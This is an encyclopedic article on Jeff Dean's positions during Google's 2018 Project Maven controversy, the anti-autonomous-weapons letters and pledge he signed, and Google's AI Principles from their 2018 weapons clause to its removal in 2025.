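# Jeff Dean, Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

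## Project Maven and the case for and against it inside Google

Jeff Dean is a computer engineer who took charge of Google's artificial intelligence (AI) work in April 2018. That spring, thousands of his colleagues were protesting against Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to label objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, and in June 2018 it published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its AI work that excluded weapons. Later arguments about Google's military work and Dean's position on it stem from these events.

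Dean was one of Google's earliest employees and, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Google veteran Jeff Dean takes over as company's AI chief*, helped create some of the technology behind the company's rise in the early 2000s. By 2018 he was leading Google Brain, its deep-learning research group. John Giannandrea oversaw both AI and search until the beginning of April, when Google split his job. Dean took over AI and kept Google Brain, and Ben Gomes took over search. Engadget (2018) reported at the time that Giannandrea was staying at Google in a more technical role. Two days later Meyer (2018) reported in *Apple Just Poached Google's AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter* that he was going to Apple to run its AI strategy.

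Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017, before Dean's appointment. The contract belonged to Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to businesses and governments. Diane Greene ran that division and had to defend the deal.

### What Maven did

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the programme on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted software to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). Allen (2017), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars and people on a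 screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, and nobody looked at most of the footage.

Maven automated the counting with neural networks, programs that learn from examples to recognise patterns. People first labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the initial training sets, with a target of a million by the end of January 2018. Engineers trained the networks on these images, and the software then picked out the objects it recognised in video from drones such as the ScanEagle and the Reaper. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the team began with 38 classes of object. Analysts reviewed the results and told the developers where the software went wrong. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The first algorithms reached analysts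 in the war against ISIS in early December 2017.

Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018, when Conger and Cameron reported it in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A company spokesperson told them that Google was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The software flagged images for a person to review. The statement was true but omitted that Google's own engineers were also working on the project. The digital-rights group EFF noticed that the protesting staff wrote as though this were the case, and documents leaked at the end of May confirmed it. According to an internal timeline reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October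 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. Engineers kept refining it with the military. They were working on detection, classification and limited tracking of objects, and were considering how to support the harder uses the military wanted.

Maven was not a lethal autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Its software labeled images for an analyst to read, and any decision to strike remained with people further along. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". But he also said in the same talk that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", so the critics did not invent the link to weapons. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who opposes autonomous weapons, told Hsu in *Google Decides Not to Renew a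 Military AI Contract* that the technology that automates reconnaissance could also serve an autonomous weapon if someone combined it with a vision-guided missile. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepted that Maven itself fired nothing, but they disagreed about how much that mattered.

### The employees' case

Word of the contract spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018. In early April, employees published an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces its text. The letter begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked Pichai to cancel Maven at once and adopt a public, enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

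The signers' moral argument began with Greene's assurances to staff that the technology would not operate or fly drones and would not launch weapons. They granted that this excluded a narrow set of direct uses, but replied that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it to assist in those tasks once it was delivered. They argued that Google would still bear responsibility after delivery: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." By their reasoning, even if Greene was sincere, Google would share responsibility for "potentially lethal outcomes" that it had no power to prevent.

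The letter also made a business argument that could persuade someone with no objection to drones. The signers wrote that Google was already struggling to keep the public's trust, and that Maven would irreparably damage its brand and its ability to compete for talent. They anticipated the reply that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, and answered that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil", and the billions of people who used its products directly set it apart from other firms.

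About 3,100 employees signed the letter in its first weeks. Nearly 4,000 had signed by mid-May, according to Gizmodo (2018), and more than 4,000 by the beginning of June. That was a little under five per cent of Google's roughly 85,000 employees.

About a dozen employees resigned, and several told Gizmodo why. Some believed that humans, not algorithms, should be responsible for such sensitive and potentially lethal work. Others complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. Google had told staff in the spring that it was drafting an ethics policy, but one employee said that the concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". Another could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google. This fits the letter's prediction about talent, but a dozen departures from a company of Google's size can't show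 that the prediction was right in general.

### The academics' letter

Groups outside Google also objected to where the technology would lead. In a March letter to Google's leaders, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, warned that AI-driven identification of objects "could quickly blur" into the identification of targets. In mid-May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, made the same argument in an open letter supporting the Google staff. Its authors included Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. More than 90 academics had signed on the day of release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. More than 700 had signed by 1 June, and the count later passed 1,000.

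Casilli (2018), one of the first signatories, reproduces the letter in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*. The letter acknowledged that human analysts were still reviewing what the software found, but warned that commanders would be tempted to weaken or drop this review as they came to regard the software as reliable. It said the Pentagon was already planning to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones, and that it was "just a short step" from there to drones that kill without meaningful human control.

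This is a forecast about how armies will behave, and in 2018 nobody could check it. American policy offered evidence both for and against it. Castelino (2018) noted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that officials said the United States would not use lethal systems that excluded human judgment from the decision, but had not ruled out using them in the future.

The academics also raised an objection that did not depend on predictions about the future. American forces carried out "signature strikes", attacks on people whom analysts singled out for their pattern of behaviour rather than for anything they were known to have done. The academics argued that better image recognition would not fix this, because the fault lies in inferring guilt from behaviour, not in the accuracy of the images. Suchman said in the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With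 Military* (2018) that her greatest concern was further reliance on "profiling and guilt by association". If she was right, Maven could do harm even with a human analyst in place at every stage, and the company's assurance about human review would not address the objection.

The authors also worried that the military might one day combine Google's data about its users with surveillance data, though they offered no evidence that Google intended this. They asked the company to end the Maven contract, to renounce military technology and the military use of personal data, and to pledge not to take part in or support autonomous weapons.

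### The defence of the contract

Greene and Google's spokespeople defended the work as "non-offensive". They said the software flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. In a 7 June 2018 statement on Google's blog, Greene wrote that the contract involved drone video and "low-res object identification using AI", and that saving lives was the "overarching intent". An analyst who sees more clearly who is in the picture may well prevent a mistaken strike, and the employees' letter does not address this argument.

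But Greene also wrote that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology", and her critics argued from nearly the same premise. She thought it limited what anyone could ask of a supplier whose products did good overall, while the signers thought it was a reason not to supply an army at all.

Google could also point out that TensorFlow is open-source, so the Pentagon could have kept using it even if Google had refused the contract. But because the software was free to everyone, what the Pentagon gained from the contract was the help of Google's engineers, which Google could have withheld.

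Greene also played down the size of the deal, telling staff that it was worth "only" $9 million. But in a September 2017 email obtained by The Intercept, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, wrote that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months and that the programme's budget would grow to $250 million a year. She called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently a reference to a contract worth up to $10 billion that Google hoped to win. Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media". The emails show that the sales team saw Maven as a way into a much larger business, though not that the work was offensive in the military sense. They gave staff a reason to doubt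 what managers told them.

According to *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury Over Defense Department Projects* (Meyer, 2018), Greene told a staff meeting in April that she was sorry Google had signed the contract before it had ethical guidelines, and promised that it would take on no more such work until it had them.

A fuller argument for helping the military came from outside Google. Paul Scharre, a former Army ranger who directed the technology programme at CNAS, told Harshaw (2018), in *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet*, that drones were used mostly for surveillance and that Maven helped people understand the footage they collected. He added that the drones were used to follow people and map terrorist networks, which fairly describes the surveillance that troubled Suchman.

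Allen, his colleague at CNAS, went further. In *AI researchers should help with some military work* (CNAS, 2018), an article for *Nature*, he argued that armies will inevitably adopt AI, as they did electricity. He saw many ethical and technical risks in the change, and argued that the military needs talented researchers, including Google's, to help it stay within ethical limits. Refusing to help therefore creates "a great moral hazard". The term usually describes taking risks at other people's expense. Here it presumably means that researchers who withdraw avoid complicity while others live with worse systems.

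Allen makes the most serious argument against the employees, because it starts from their view that the work is dangerous. But it depends on researchers having some influence over how the military uses what they build. The timeline The Intercept obtained describes Google's engineers adapting the product to the customer's wishes, which is different from setting limits on its use.

Russell and Dean both took middle positions. Russell did not oppose all military AI, and thought reconnaissance, logistics and missile defence could be ethical uses. He told Hsu that if a treaty against autonomous weapons were in force, Google's researchers could do defence work without fearing that their AI would be used to kill people. Dean accepted some services for the military but expressed reservations about AI for autonomous weapons, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts*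 (2018).

### The decision not to renew

On Friday 1 June 2018, Greene told a meeting of Google Cloud staff that the company would not renew the contract. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes her as saying, "There will be no follow-on to Maven." People at the meeting told reporters her reasons. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she said the backlash had been bad for the company and that Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work. By that account, the employees' warning about reputation had been decisive. Greene did not say the work had been wrong, and her statement six days later defended its purpose.

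The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. It was unclear what else Google had promised. The organisers told the petition's signers in a celebratory email that Google would not pursue "similar" Pentagon contracts, but sources told The Intercept (2018) that the company had not committed to forgo other military AI work. Fortune (2026) credited the revolt with making Google wary of defence projects in general.

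Project Maven continued. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email to staff obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

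## What Dean said and signed, 2015 to 2018

Reporters asked Dean about weapons at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, when he had run Google's AI division for about a month. SiliconANGLE's *At Google I/O, AI, Android P, a little soul-searching* (2018) dates his presentation there to 8 May 2018. The employees' letter was public by then, but Greene had not yet announced that Google would let the Maven contract lapse.

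### What he told reporters in May 2018

Dean told VentureBeat that he did not believe Google should be in the business of making autonomous weapons. He had personally signed an open letter, "about six or nine months ago", saying that he "was opposed to using machine learning for autonomous weapons". He described Google's choices as "a continuum of what decisions we want to make". At one end, it seemed fine to him for the armed forces to use Gmail. He put autonomous weapons at the other end and thought most people had qualms about them.

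Dean gave no other examples on the continuum. VentureBeat brought up Maven as background, but he does not mention it in any of the printed answers, so he did not say whether it was closer to the email or to the weapon. One could argue that it was closer to the email, because Maven's software, like Gmail, left every decision about force to people. But Google's engineers were adapting Maven to a military customer's needs, while the armed forces would get Gmail in much the same form as everyone else, which could support placing Maven closer to the weapon. VentureBeat also noted that Dean did not say whether he had signed the employees' letter.

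Dean came closest to addressing the dispute in a CNBC interview on the same day. ETF Trends quoted parts of it and put one answer under the heading "Drone Targeting", without printing the question. Dean said that as a company "we're debating what kinds of work we want to be doing". This was accurate, since Google was drafting its ethics policy that spring, but it did not commit him to a position. He was new in his post and Maven belonged to Google Cloud, which may explain his caution.

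Dean went on to say that Google released open-source tools to everyone, and that some people would use them for "things we might not be comfortable with". He called the underlying technology "sort of neutral" and said that what mattered was how people used it. This fits his objection to autonomous weapons, which are one use of machine learning. The argument holds for a free program like TensorFlow, but less well for a contract, where the supplier knows the customer and can refuse the work. Dean did not say that he meant it to cover contracts.

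He also told CNBC that technology companies should advise governments about AI, because they had the expertise and could describe where the technology was going. He wanted officials to think carefully about its effects five or ten years ahead. He did not say what Google should tell officials about weapons.

### Which letter he had signed

Six to nine months before the interview was between August and early November 2017. One prominent letter fits those dates, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, dated 20 August 2017. Its signers asked the governments meeting under that treaty to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. But they signed as founders and heads of AI and robotics companies. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman signed for DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Geoffrey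 Hinton, a prominent researcher at Google, signed as the founder of an earlier company. Dean's name is not on the list.

Dean cannot have meant the employees' letter, because Google's wider staff learned of the Maven contract only in late February 2018, less than three months before the interview. He also cannot have meant the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), whose page is dated 6 June, four weeks after he spoke.

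The best candidate is an open letter that AI researchers launched on 28 July 2015. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban* lists Dean among the letter's signers, along with Hinton and Peter Norvig, Google's research director. The subject matches Dean's description, but the letter was nearly three years old when he spoke. He had said he didn't know exactly when he signed, so the simplest explanation is that he misremembered.

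He may also have signed late, because the letter stayed open for years. An early copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 20,171 signers, and the Future of Life Institute's page for the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) later gave 34,378. But the Campaign wrote that Dean and the others co-signed in July 2015. The identification is probable, but it depends on the Campaign's account and on Dean having been wrong about the date.

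In a later newsletter about the end of the Maven contract, VentureBeat (2018) wrote that more than 3,000 Google employees, "including AI chief Jeff Dean", had signed letters against taking part in autonomous weaponry. This mixes up two letters. The figure of 3,000 comes from the employees' letter against Maven, and the opposition to autonomous weapons comes from the letter Dean had described in May. "Letters" may have been meant to cover both, but a reader would easily conclude that Dean had joined the protest against Maven, which nothing he said in the May interview supports.

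### What the 2015 letter asked for

Dean had apparently agreed to the 2015 letter before anyone at Google was arguing about Maven. As an example of autonomous weapons, the letter describes armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria. It excludes cruise missiles, and also remotely piloted drones if people make all the targeting decisions.

They argued mainly that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons do not need costly materials that are hard to obtain, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They expected these weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They acknowledged the argument that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that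 owns the machines, but said it also makes going to war easier.

The letter also compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and who have broadly supported the treaties that ban them. It said most AI researchers felt the same about AI weapons, and it warned of a public backlash that would hold back the field's benefits.

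The letter did not argue against working for the military. It said AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, "without creating new tools for killing people", and called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Signers asked governments to act and promised nothing about their own work.

### The pledge of July 2018

The Future of Life Institute, a research institute concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the 2018 pledge. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced the pledge on 18 July at an AI conference in Stockholm, six weeks after Google published its AI Principles. By then more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, according to the institute's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The institute later counted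 5,218 signatures. Some of the signatories had earlier asked the United Nations to consider regulation, but they had never before pledged individually not to develop the weapons, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).

Dean is fifth among the individuals on the signatory list of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, as "Jeffrey Dean, Lead of Google Research and Machine Intelligence". Conn's release highlights Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and several others but does not mention Dean. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) named him that month. Jay Yagnik, a vice president of Google AI, and a number of Google's software engineers also signed.

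DeepMind signed as an organisation and is listed first among the organisations. Neither Google nor Alphabet is on the list, so Dean's signature committed only him, not his employer. DeepMind had told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a treaty ban, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained in spring 2018 that Google and Alphabet had not taken a position.

The pledge makes a moral argument and a strategic one. Dean gave no reasons of his own in the May interviews, so these arguments and those of 2015 are the nearest thing to a statement of his reasoning from that time. The moral argument is that nobody should hand a machine the decision to take a human life, because "others – or nobody" will be held culpable for it. A government could try to answer this by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia who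 helped organise the pledge, gave a reason that would still apply under such a law. He told Conn that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies.

The strategic argument is that lethal autonomous weapons would destabilise every country. The signers warned that these weapons remove "the risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing. Presumably they meant that an attacker could avoid losing soldiers, hide its identity and rely on fewer people willing to kill. They thought the weapons would be most dangerous when linked to surveillance data. They also feared that one group acting alone could start an arms race that international institutions lack the means to manage.

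This is a forecast, and it is a better argument for a treaty than for a personal promise. If the weapons are cheap and will spread once one power builds them, a few thousand people cannot prevent that by refusing to help. The organisers replied that refusal creates stigma. Tegmark likened the weapons to bioweapons and praised AI leaders for carrying out a policy that politicians had "thus far failed to put into effect". The signers also asked for national and international laws, and presented their promise as the standard they would keep until such laws existed.

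Signers promise neither to participate in nor to "support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Participation is fairly clear, and would include writing the targeting software for such a weapon, but the pledge does not define support. An executive who funds a team building one surely supports it. It is less clear whether a company's chief of AI does so when the company sells an army a general model that the army might later build into a weapon. The difference rarely matters for a university researcher, but it mattered a good deal for Dean because other people at Google built products on his division's research. The pledge does not require signers to resign or to campaign against an employer's contracts, and it creates no body to check compliance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner contrasted the pledge with what he saw as Dean's failure to stop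 Google's own military deal in 2026.

### What the pledge leaves open

The pledge does not cover weapons under human control. Conn explained that it excludes the drones of the time because people controlled them, and that it also excludes autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons because "lethal" implies killing a human. An engineer could keep the pledge and still improve the guidance of a missile that a soldier aims and fires.

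The pledge is less clear about how much control a person must have. In 2015 the standard was "meaningful human control", but the word "meaningful" does not appear in the pledge, which describes weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention". In Conn's explanation, the test is whether a person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force. A soldier who approves a machine's chosen target after a two-second glance might satisfy that test, even though the academics' letter had warned about this weakening of human review.

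Intelligence analysis also falls outside the definition. Google kept working on Maven until March 2019, eight months after Dean signed, which did not breach his promise if labelling drone footage is separate from building an autonomous weapon. Other signers disagreed with each other about such work. Lucy Suchman, who helped write the academics' letter against Maven, signed the pledge, and so did Russell, who thought reconnaissance could be an ethical use of AI. A signature on the pledge is therefore poor evidence of what someone thought about Maven.

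The signers did not mention general-purpose software such as email, cloud storage or TensorFlow. They began by saying that people need to distinguish "between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI" in military systems, which implies that some military uses are acceptable. Dean's remark about Gmail is consistent with that.

### Opposing autonomous weapons and opposing military work

Dean and the protesting employees agreed that Google should not build autonomous weapons. The employees also wanted it to give up all other "warfare technology", including software whose results a person reviews. Dean did not ask for that in his remarks that spring or in the letters he is known to have signed.

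The case for Dean's narrower line is that it condemns one wrong that people can oppose whatever they think of armies. Suchman and Russell could both sign the pledge, and the Future of Life Institute lists 30 countries that endorsed a ban. A treaty needs that breadth of agreement. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are a useful precedent, because chemists and biologists could support them without refusing all military work. A general refusal would also rule out systems that protect civilians, which the 2015 letter said AI could provide. "Warfare technology" is also hard to define. Armies use email to fight wars, so anyone who wants Google to build no warfare technology has to explain whether that includes Gmail.

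The best argument for the employees' wider rule is that Google can be sure of keeping it. Dean's objection depends on whether a person decides on each attack, and the military settles that long after Google's engineers have finished. If the military later removes the analyst who reviews the software's results, Google may never find out, because such programmes are often secret. But Google always knows whether it has signed a contract to build something for the military. So even someone who cares only about autonomous weapons could have good reason to support the wider rule.

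The employees' supporters also objected to harms that occur while people are still in charge. The Future of Life Institute, reporting on the academics' letter, quoted the warning that automating targeted killing further "will only make it less accountable". This resembles the pledge's argument about blame but applies earlier, because responsibility can blur when software supplies most of the grounds for a strike, even if an officer gives the order. Someone who signed the pledge because of its argument about culpability would have to explain why that concern begins only once no human is involved.

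The narrower line seems right for Gmail, which would not become a weapon without human supervision. It is harder to defend for Maven, because an autonomous weapon would need the same kind of object recognition. Dean's continuum allows for this distinction, but he did not give a view on the products between his two examples. Those products included the image analysis Google was already supplying to the Pentagon and the cloud computing it hoped to sell.

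## Google's rule on weapons, from 2018 to its removal in 2025

Pichai announced Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract. He called them "concrete standards" that would govern the company's research, products and business decisions. In May, Dean had described a range with Gmail at one end and autonomous weapons at the other, and the principles were Google's attempt to set a limit between them.

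### The text of 2018

The principles began with seven aims for Google's AI. It should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be made available for uses that fit the principles. In judging those uses, Pichai wrote, Google would consider a technology's main purpose, how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one, whether it was unique or widely available, and how large its effects would be. Google would also consider whether it was supplying a general tool, such as Gmail, or building something to order, as with Maven.

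Pichai then named four kinds of application for which Google would not design or deploy AI:

- Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints.
- Weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause injury to people or "directly facilitate" it.
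- Surveillance technologies that break "internationally accepted norms".
- Anything with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

Google could weigh benefits against risks only under the rule on overall harm. It promised to refuse anything the weapons clause prohibited, however useful.

Pichai added that Google would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas", such as cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would actively look for more. The employees had asked for a policy against all "warfare technology", but Google's policy ruled out only some weapons.

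### Four test cases

The table compares the weapons clause with the employees' demand and with the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that Dean signed six weeks later.

| Case | Weapons clause | Employees' demand | 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email for troops | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Maven's image labelling | Disputed, probably allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Missile defence | Depends on the reading | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
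| A drone that picks and attacks people by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Email is the easy case, because in her own post on 7 June Greene listed "productivity tools" among the things Google would continue to supply to government. The employees' demand probably allows email too, because they were protesting against a product that Google was adapting for an army, not an ordinary email account.

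Maven is much harder to classify. Its software sorted drone footage, and what an analyst learns from the footage may lead to a strike or prevent one, so it is hard to call injury the software's principal purpose. But Google had also excluded technology that "directly" facilitates injury, without explaining how direct the connection had to be. Someone who thinks a strike begins with a labelled image could argue that Maven fails this test. The rule on surveillance might apply too. Peter Asaro, who helped write the academics' letter, said in Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that, depending on how one read that rule, Google should have rejected Maven because of its ties to drone surveillance and potentially to targeted killing. Google employees told Gizmodo that they could not tell whether the principles would prevent another contract like Maven.

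Whether Google's pledge ruled out work on missile defence depends on its grammar. If the phrase about principal purpose describes only the "other technologies", Google had given up every weapon, including an interceptor that only hits missiles. If the phrase also describes the weapons, the pledge is narrower and allows the interceptor, because nobody built it to injure people. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, took the narrower reading and complained that it was unclear which weapons the pledge covered. Pichai's plainer statement in the same post as the pledge, that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons", supports the broader reading. The pledge does not cover systems that only defend against other weapons.

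All three rules forbid a drone that finds and attacks people on its own, and Google's aim of keeping AI under "appropriate human direction and control" also counts against it. But Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher at Oxford, pointed out in Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* that a rule about "injury to people" might still permit cyberattacks and autonomous weapons aimed at buildings. The pledge leaves the same gap, which the employees' demand would close.

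In another respect Google's rule went further than the pledge, because it also excluded weapons that injure people while a soldier controls them. Google had therefore already ruled out almost everything the pledge forbade Dean to build. The pledge also committed him not to "support" such weapons, and it would still bind him if Google changed its rule.

### How Google applied the principles in 2018 and after

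On the day of the announcement, a Google representative said the company would likely not have taken part in Maven if the principles had existed earlier. According to The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, the work was hypothetically permissible because it was "non-offensive", but the representative considered it too close for comfort. Bloomberg reported, without the "likely", that Google would not have bid.

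This was better for the protesters than the text of the principles, because it meant that Google intended to avoid some work the principles allowed. But Google hadn't written that intention into the principles, so it could change its mind without revising them.

Google soon considered a larger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), which was the Pentagon's planned cloud-computing contract, worth up to $10 billion over as much as a decade. In June 2018 Google told The Verge that it would still pursue the parts of JEDI that fitted its principles. Nix (2018) reported in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* that the company withdrew on 8 October. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles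 and because parts of the contract required government certifications that it did not have.

In its first reason, Google treated uncertainty about how the Pentagon would use the cloud service as grounds for staying out. Google presumably could not find out in advance, because a customer can run almost anything on a general cloud service. In June, by contrast, Greene had defended Maven partly by saying that Google could not control every later use of its technology. The second reason makes it hard to say how much business the principles cost Google, because a bidder without the right certifications might well have lost anyway.

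Castelino reported that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principles and urged Google to support a treaty as well. The reception inside the company was lukewarm. One employee called the principles "a hollow PR statement", while another thought they were a good start that reduced some of the risks the protesters had worried about.

Outside critics concentrated on surveillance. Asaro objected that governments dispute the international norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. If so, a promise to respect accepted norms gives little guidance on these practices. Kelleher added that the United States was rewriting many international norms at the time. Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at EFF, told Gizmodo that it might be more comforting if Google avoided building AI surveillance systems altogether. He thought most of the principles were well considered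 and recommended similar ones to other companies, but he wanted independent and transparent review of how Google applied them.

Google reviewed projects internally, through three groups that it described in December 2018. A "responsible innovation team" made the first assessment, senior experts from across Alphabet advised, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. They had completed more than 100 reviews in six months. The reviews led Google to hold back a general-purpose facial-recognition service while it worked through the policy questions. The cases Google published in its updates up to 2020 covered subjects such as synthetic speech and gender bias in translation, but no military contracts, so outsiders could not see how the reviewers interpreted "principal purpose" or "directly facilitate".

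Google did seek outside advice. In 2019 it announced a panel of external advisers in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, then ended it and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. It also commissioned a human-rights assessment of a celebrity-recognition tool, and says the assessment influenced the tool's design. Such advice is useful, but Eckersley had asked for someone independent to check whether Google was keeping its own rules.

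### Dean's part in the principles

There is no evidence that Dean drafted the AI Principles. 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) credits Pichai, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and "other top brass", and says they had been working on the text since the employees' backlash began. Synced (2020) reports that Google researchers began developing the principles earlier, in the summer of 2017, before Google signed the Maven contract. Greene wrote that her division had worked closely with "our leading AI researchers" to guide the principles. Dean led Google Brain throughout this period and all of Google's AI work for the last two months of it, so it would be surprising if nobody consulted him, but none of these accounts names him.

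Dean's part in explaining the principles is easier to establish. In June 2019 he and Kent Walker published *Responsible AI*, a Google post on progress in the principles' first year. They reported that thousands of employees had taken training in machine-learning fairness and described two reviews.

One review concerned a research paper on software that could learn to imitate a new speaker's voice from relatively little data. The reviewers worried that people might use it to deceive others. They approved the paper after finding that arbitrary recordings from the internet would not be good enough to copy a voice, and that listeners could tell the copies from the originals. The other review concerned an online hub where outside organisations would share trained AI models, which Google could not easily check one by one. The team went ahead with the launch, relying on terms of service and on users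 to report problems.

So Dean publicly supported the principles and the way Google enforced them. But his post with Walker did not discuss weapons, Maven or JEDI, so it does not show how Dean interpreted the weapons clause. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reprinted the clause in full, also without a military example.

Dean also signed a general statement in 2023 about why Google works on AI, along with Hassabis, Marian Croak, Pichai and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They wrote that AI could deliver on its potential only if those involved "collectively earn public trust". Two years later, Hassabis and Manyika announced the end of the weapons clause.

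Dean may also have helped decide individual cases. Google said that a council of senior executives decided cases that might affect several products, and as head of AI he was an obvious candidate for it. But Google's published descriptions of the council did not list its members, so his membership is a guess.

### The revision of 4 February 2025

*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the four exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. On 4 February Google deleted all four, including the rules on surveillance, overall harm and international law as well as the weapons clause.

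Hassabis, who by then ran all of Google DeepMind, and Manyika announced the new version in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, which has the same main title as Dean and Walker's 2019 post. The new version replaced the seven aims with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hassabis and Manyika also wrote that Google would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks", and would consider whether the work required custom development or only widely available technology.

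In 2018 Google had already promised human control, distinguished custom work from general tools, and used almost the same words about benefits and risks. But it then weighed benefits against risks for technologies that might do overall harm, and excluded weapons from this test. From 2025 it could apply the test to weapons too, and approve a weapon if the benefits seemed large enough.

International law was a weak substitute for the deleted clause. It allowed armies to use many weapons designed to injure people, and no treaty specifically banned lethal autonomous weapons. Under the new text, Google could still refuse to build a drone that picks its own human targets because it lacked human oversight or was too dangerous, but the company no longer had a rule against building one.

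### The case for the change and against it

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that since 2018 AI had gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had meanwhile published common standards for it, including frameworks from the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization. They also wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should therefore work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

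Hassabis expanded on this ten days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that large language models were no longer limited to a few companies and that many had become commodities. He also thought that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited".

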